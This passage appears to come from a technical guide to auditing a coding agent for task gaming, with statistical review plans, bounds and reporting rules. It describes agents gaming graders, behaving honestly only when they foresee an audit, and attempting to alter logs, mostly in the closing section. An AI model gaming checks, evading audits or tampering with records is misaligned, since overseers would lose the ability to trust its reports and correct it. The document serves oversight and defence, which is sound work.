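These studies tested single replies, short stories, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to conversations with several turns, which multiplies together the ratios for all of the model's turns, but they didn't test it. In principle the same formula covers an agent that uses tools, because the tools respond in the same way whichever model calls them, so their responses cancel out of the weight. The agent's own tokens don't cancel, however, and a long session has far too many of them for the method to work if the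 alteration lasts throughout.

Sampling from an altered model also doesn't correct for a judge's false positives. Suppose an agent games a task in 1 run out of 10,000, and the altered version in 1 out of 5. In 500 altered runs, about 400 are honest, and a judge with a 1% false-positive rate flags four of them. Each honest run has a weight of about 1.25, because the alteration made honest runs slightly less likely. Those four flags alone put the estimated gaming rate at 1%, a hundred times the true rate. Experts would have to confirm every flag, but that is feasible with only about 100 flags, and needing so few reviews is probably the method's most attractive feature for an auditor with a small review budget.

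A model pushed towards gaming may do it crudely, as METR found when it told models to misbehave, while the original model's rare gaming may be subtle. If none of the n runs shows gaming, the upper bound on the original model's gaming rate is about 3/(λn), as it is for logged outputs, but here λ is the share of runs written entirely by the original model.

Even with perfect estimates for individual tasks, an operator would still need to sample many different tasks at random, as in uniform replay, to bound the rate across a month's work. The altered model is better suited to narrower questions, such as how often the agent exploits one grader that the operator already suspects.

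An operator could test importance sampling on a task with a known loophole and a program that detects its use. If the agent exploits the loophole in about 1% of runs, 10,000 direct runs would contain about 100 cases, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 20%. The operator could then make repeated estimates from the altered agent, using sessions of realistic length, and compare them with that rate. This would show whether the weights stay usable before anyone relies on them for rates too low to check directly.

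## A complete audit plan for 3,000 reviews

The coding agent's operator can use one month's budget to bound the gaming rate, estimate it and find cases to fix. The operator randomly draws 2,000 outputs from the whole month and 700 from the 20,000 flagged outputs, then adds 300 planted cases, which are outputs already known to be gamed. Reviewers receive all 3,000 in one shuffled pile without knowing which group an output came from.

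Whenever a reviewer reports gaming, an expert checks the verdict. Planted cases go through the same check, so the measured recall covers both the review and the expert check. This adds more than 300 checks to the 3,000 reviews, though confirming a suspected trick should take less time than looking for one.

### Why 2,000, 700 and 300

The 2,000 random reviews are used to calculate the upper bound on the gaming rate. Making all 3,000 reviews random would lower the bound, but the operator still couldn't show within one month that the rate is below the tolerable 1 in 1,000 unless reviewers never missed a case. If reviewers catch 95% of cases, 3,000 clean random reviews give an upper bound of 0.105%.

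Random reviews also cover outputs the monitor classifies as safe. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with those triggered by a monitor, so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

The US tax agency, the IRS, also keeps its random audits separate from its targeted ones. It estimates how much tax goes unpaid using only its random audits, about 15,000 returns a year, and selects other returns by risk to recover money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to combine the two, using records from 2006 to 2014 and 600 audits a year. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million from random selection, but its estimate of average underpayment was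 off by 16.4%. Random selection weighted towards risky returns recovered $41.5 million and was almost unbiased, but its estimates varied about twice as much as those from purely random selection.

Nearly half of the randomly selected returns needed a correction of at least $200. Gaming by the coding agent is several hundred times rarer, so a weighted estimate could depend on a single unflagged case. That is a good reason to base the bound on a separate random sample.

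The 700 flagged reviews should find about 27 cases, and the 2,000 random reviews about two. If one trick accounts for a tenth of the flagged gaming, the flagged reviews have a 93% chance of finding it, compared with 14% for the random reviews. Doubling the flagged reviews by cutting random ones would double the number of cases found, though many would probably be repeats, and would raise the bound from 0.20% to 0.31%.

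These finds depend on a cut-off that keeps false alarms low. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) argue in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that when human review is the bottleneck, the false-positive rate of AI triage matters as much as its detection rate. Suppose the operator lowers the cut-off until the monitor flags 10% of outputs and catches 90% of the gaming. Only 0.9% of the flagged outputs would then be gamed, and 700 reviews would find about six cases instead of 27.

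The 300 planted cases are harder to justify, because 100 planted cases and 2,200 random reviews would give a slightly better bound of 0.19%. Planting 300 allows 100 cases for each of three kinds of gaming, which makes it easier to see whether reviewers tend to miss one kind. But about one output in nine in the pile is then gamed, which may inflate the measured recall. An operator who already knows what the reviewers tend to miss should plant fewer.

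The table shows how other priorities would change the plan. It assumes that reviewers catch 95% of planted cases, and the bound applies if they find no gaming in the random sample.

| Priority | Random | Flagged | Planted | Expected finds | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced plan | 2,000 | 700 | 300 | 28 | 0.20% |
| Lowest bound | 2,900 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 0.14% |
| Finding cases | 500 | 2,400 | 100 | 92 | 0.83% |
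| Measuring recall | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.26% |

### If the random sample is clean

There is about a 15% chance that reviewers find no gaming in the coding agent's random sample. If that happens and they catch 285 of the 300 planted cases, the operator can calculate an upper bound on detectable gaming and a lower bound on recall, allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each. Detectable gaming is then at most 0.184% of outputs, and recall is at least 91.9%. Dividing 0.184% by 91.9% gives an upper bound of 0.20% on the total gaming rate, or about 2,000 outputs a month. This is twice the tolerable rate, so the operator can't claim to have met it.

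If recall were known to be exactly 95%, the bound would be 0.158%. The operator can remove much of the difference by dividing the 5% unevenly: 4.5% for the random sample and 0.5% for recall gives a bound of 0.171%. The operator has to choose this split before seeing the results.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting the error. It tests whether a failure rate is below a tolerance, using a judge whose error rates are estimated from a small human-labelled set. A single threshold accounts for both the uncertainty in those error rates and the sampling variance. The paper finds that practical methods have noticeably less power than a test that uses the judge's exact error rates. Its main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, where failures are common, but its formula relies on a normal approximation, which is unsafe for rare gaming. Here the formula would turn a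 clean sample into a bound of 0.142%, which is lower than the correct bound for a known recall of 95%, so splitting the error is safer, though cruder.

Epidemiologists correct disease surveys in a similar way. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) combines a survey with two reference groups, one of known positives to measure missed cases and one of known negatives to measure false alarms. The audit plan has no group of known negatives (honest outputs) because an expert checks every apparent case. Any false alarms the expert misses would make the upper bound too high, which is safer than making it too low.

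The flagged reviews can't lower the bound, but they can show that the agent is gaming even when the random sample is clean. If they contain 27 confirmed cases, the operator can say with 95% confidence that at least about 550 of the month's flagged outputs were gamed. Combining both samples by stratum and correcting for the monitor's recall gives an estimated overall rate of 0.077%. If the flagged reviews were clean too, they would put an upper bound of about 0.011% on the share of all outputs that were both flagged and gamed, which is useful evidence about the tricks the monitor can detect.

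A suitable final statement would be:

> Reviewers found no gaming in 2,000 outputs drawn at random from this month's 1,000,000, and caught 285 of 300 planted cases. With 95% confidence, the gaming rate was at most 0.20%, so we have not shown that it was below our limit of 0.1%. Reviewers also confirmed 27 cases in a separate sample of 700 flagged outputs, and we estimate an overall rate of 0.077%.

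A second clean month would be just enough to pass the agent. With 4,000 clean random reviews and 570 of 600 planted cases caught, the upper bound on the average rate over the two months is 0.099%. The operator can plan for two months from the start without a penalty for checking twice, because no first-month result could have passed the agent. An agent that games 1 output in 10,000 would have a 68% chance of two clean months, while the coding agent would have about a 2% chance.

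### If the random sample contains two cases

Two cases are a more likely result for the coding agent, with a probability of about 27%. Two in 2,000 is 0.1%, and correcting for 95% recall gives an estimate of 0.105%, with an upper bound of 0.39%. At $50 per gamed output, repairs would cost about $53,000 a month at the estimated rate and about $196,000 at the upper bound, while the operator had accepted $50,000. The agent hasn't passed, but the operator can't say that it is over the limit, since the rate could be well below 0.1%.

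The auditor can use the flagged reviews to roughly halve the estimate's standard error. About 40 of the 2,000 random outputs will also be flagged, which gives about 740 flagged reviews and 1,960 unflagged ones. The combined estimate weights each group by its true share of all outputs. Suppose the original 700 flagged reviews contain 27 cases. If the monitor flagged both cases in the random sample, the combined estimate is 0.083%. If it missed one, the estimate is 0.132%, and the operator should study that output first because it may reveal a trick that the monitor can't detect.

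The operator should fix the problems the reviewers found and start a new audit on the repaired agent's outputs, rather than review more outputs from the same month. Even if reviewers found no further cases, the random sample would have to grow to about 7,900 to bring the bound below 0.1%, and stopping whenever the result looked good would make a wrongful pass more likely.

The 27 flagged cases are the best guide to what to repair. If 18 of them exploit the same grader, fixing it would remove about two thirds of the flagged gaming and reduce the overall rate to about 0.046%. The chance of two clean months would rise from 2% to 17%. The agent would still probably fail, so the operator would need to find more of the tricks or plan a larger audit that the agent can pass despite a few cases of gaming.

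### What to fix in writing beforehand

The operator should write down the rules before anyone reads an output, because many reasonable choices give different answers. For this plan, the document would include:

- The unit and population: one output, and every output the agent produces in the calendar month, including those that fail their tests.
- The definition of gaming, with rulings on borderline cases. Failed attempts don't count towards the rate, but reviewers record them separately.
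- The monitor's version and cut-off, the size of each sample, and how the auditor will draw it.
- The calculation: the bound comes from the random sample alone, the estimate from both samples, and the 5% error splits evenly.
- The stopping rule: reviewers finish all 3,000 reviews whatever they find, and the agent can pass only after two clean months.
- The treatment of outputs that reviewers can't judge, for example because a record is missing.

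The result can depend on the last rule. If ten of the 2,000 random outputs had missing records, counting them as gamed would raise the upper bound from 0.20% to about 1%. Dropping them would keep the bound at 0.20%, but it would then apply only to outputs with complete records. An auditor who chose between these options after seeing the verdicts would be tempted to drop them.

Zhu and Chang (2026) give an example of such commitments in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*. They simulated a system with 24 components and tested how often their method reported a fault in a healthy component. Before the final test, they set a tolerance of 20% and chose the component as the unit. The method raised no false reports in the 20 components with enough data, so they reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-report rate. Counting each component separately under each set of operating conditions would have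 given no false reports in 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%, but those cases share components and may not be independent. Zhu and Chang had already chosen the unit, so they treated the lower bound as descriptive only.

### What to report afterwards

A worse audit is more likely to find zero cases, so reporting only the count rewards an operator for reviewing fewer outputs and using less capable reviewers. If reviewers find no cases in 200 random outputs, the upper bound on the gaming rate is 2.0%, compared with 0.20% for 2,000 outputs at the same recall. If the reviewers of those 2,000 outputs had caught only 150 of the 300 planted cases, the bound would be 0.42%. Reporting the upper bound therefore gives the operator a reason to review more outputs and train better reviewers.

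The report should also give the raw counts for each sample, the method, how the error was split, and the number of planted cases caught for each kind of gaming, so that a reader can recompute the bound. The planted cases should be reported by kind because an average can hide low recall for one kind.

To check the estimate, readers also need the selection probabilities. Each output had a 0.2% chance of entering the random sample, and each flagged output had a further 3.5% chance of entering the flagged sample. The report should list exclusions with reasons and state how many apparent cases the experts overturned. Zhu and Chang treat exclusions as results, reporting that only 55 of their 72 combinations of component and conditions had enough reference data and that one more dropped out later. They also give each claim its own verdict. For the coding agent, a single pass or fail would hide either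 that gaming was confirmed or that an upper bound below 0.1% was not shown.

### An unpredictable draw and intact records

All of these calculations assume that the reviewed outputs resemble the unreviewed ones. An agent that could foresee an audit could break this assumption by behaving honestly only when it expected one. If it foresaw half of the selections and kept those outputs honest, reviewers would find half the true rate, however many outputs they read. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that the estimated rate is unbiased for every possible agent only if the agent can't tell before it acts whether an audit will follow. It also proves that auditing more often does not repair a leaked draw. The operator should therefore draw the samples after the month's outputs are complete, which ensures that the agent can't know the selections when it acts.

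Gans and Holden reach a related conclusion with a model in which rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn the draw in advance, and the operator can make penalties large enough. Large penalties alone can't make up for a predictable draw. They let the operator audit rarely, but an agent gains most from predicting the draw when audits are rare.

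Reviewers can recognise gaming only if its traces survive in the records. An output whose evidence has been erased looks honest, so reading more such outputs doesn't help. Planted cases can't reveal this problem unless their records were exposed to the same risk of alteration. Reviewers might catch 95% of the planted cases, whose records are complete, and none of the gaming that an agent has covered up. Gans and Holden also show that the share of continuing violators an audit catches can fall as auditing becomes stricter, so recall measured in an earlier month may overstate recall after the operator tightens the audit.

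Records are safest when stored where the agent can't change them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a laboratory study of reward hacking, recorded every action outside the container in which its agents worked. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to modify local logs, but investigators had other records. Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts they know of, and that the failures were in the size of the penalty and the timing of the draw. OpenAI had fixed its grader in advance, which made it worthwhile for the agents to learn how it worked.

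Reviewers also have to use the protected records. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's investigators warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped them read the transcripts, often adopted the perspective of the agent under review without questioning it. A reviewer of the coding agent should compare the submitted code with the log of actions before reading the agent's explanation.
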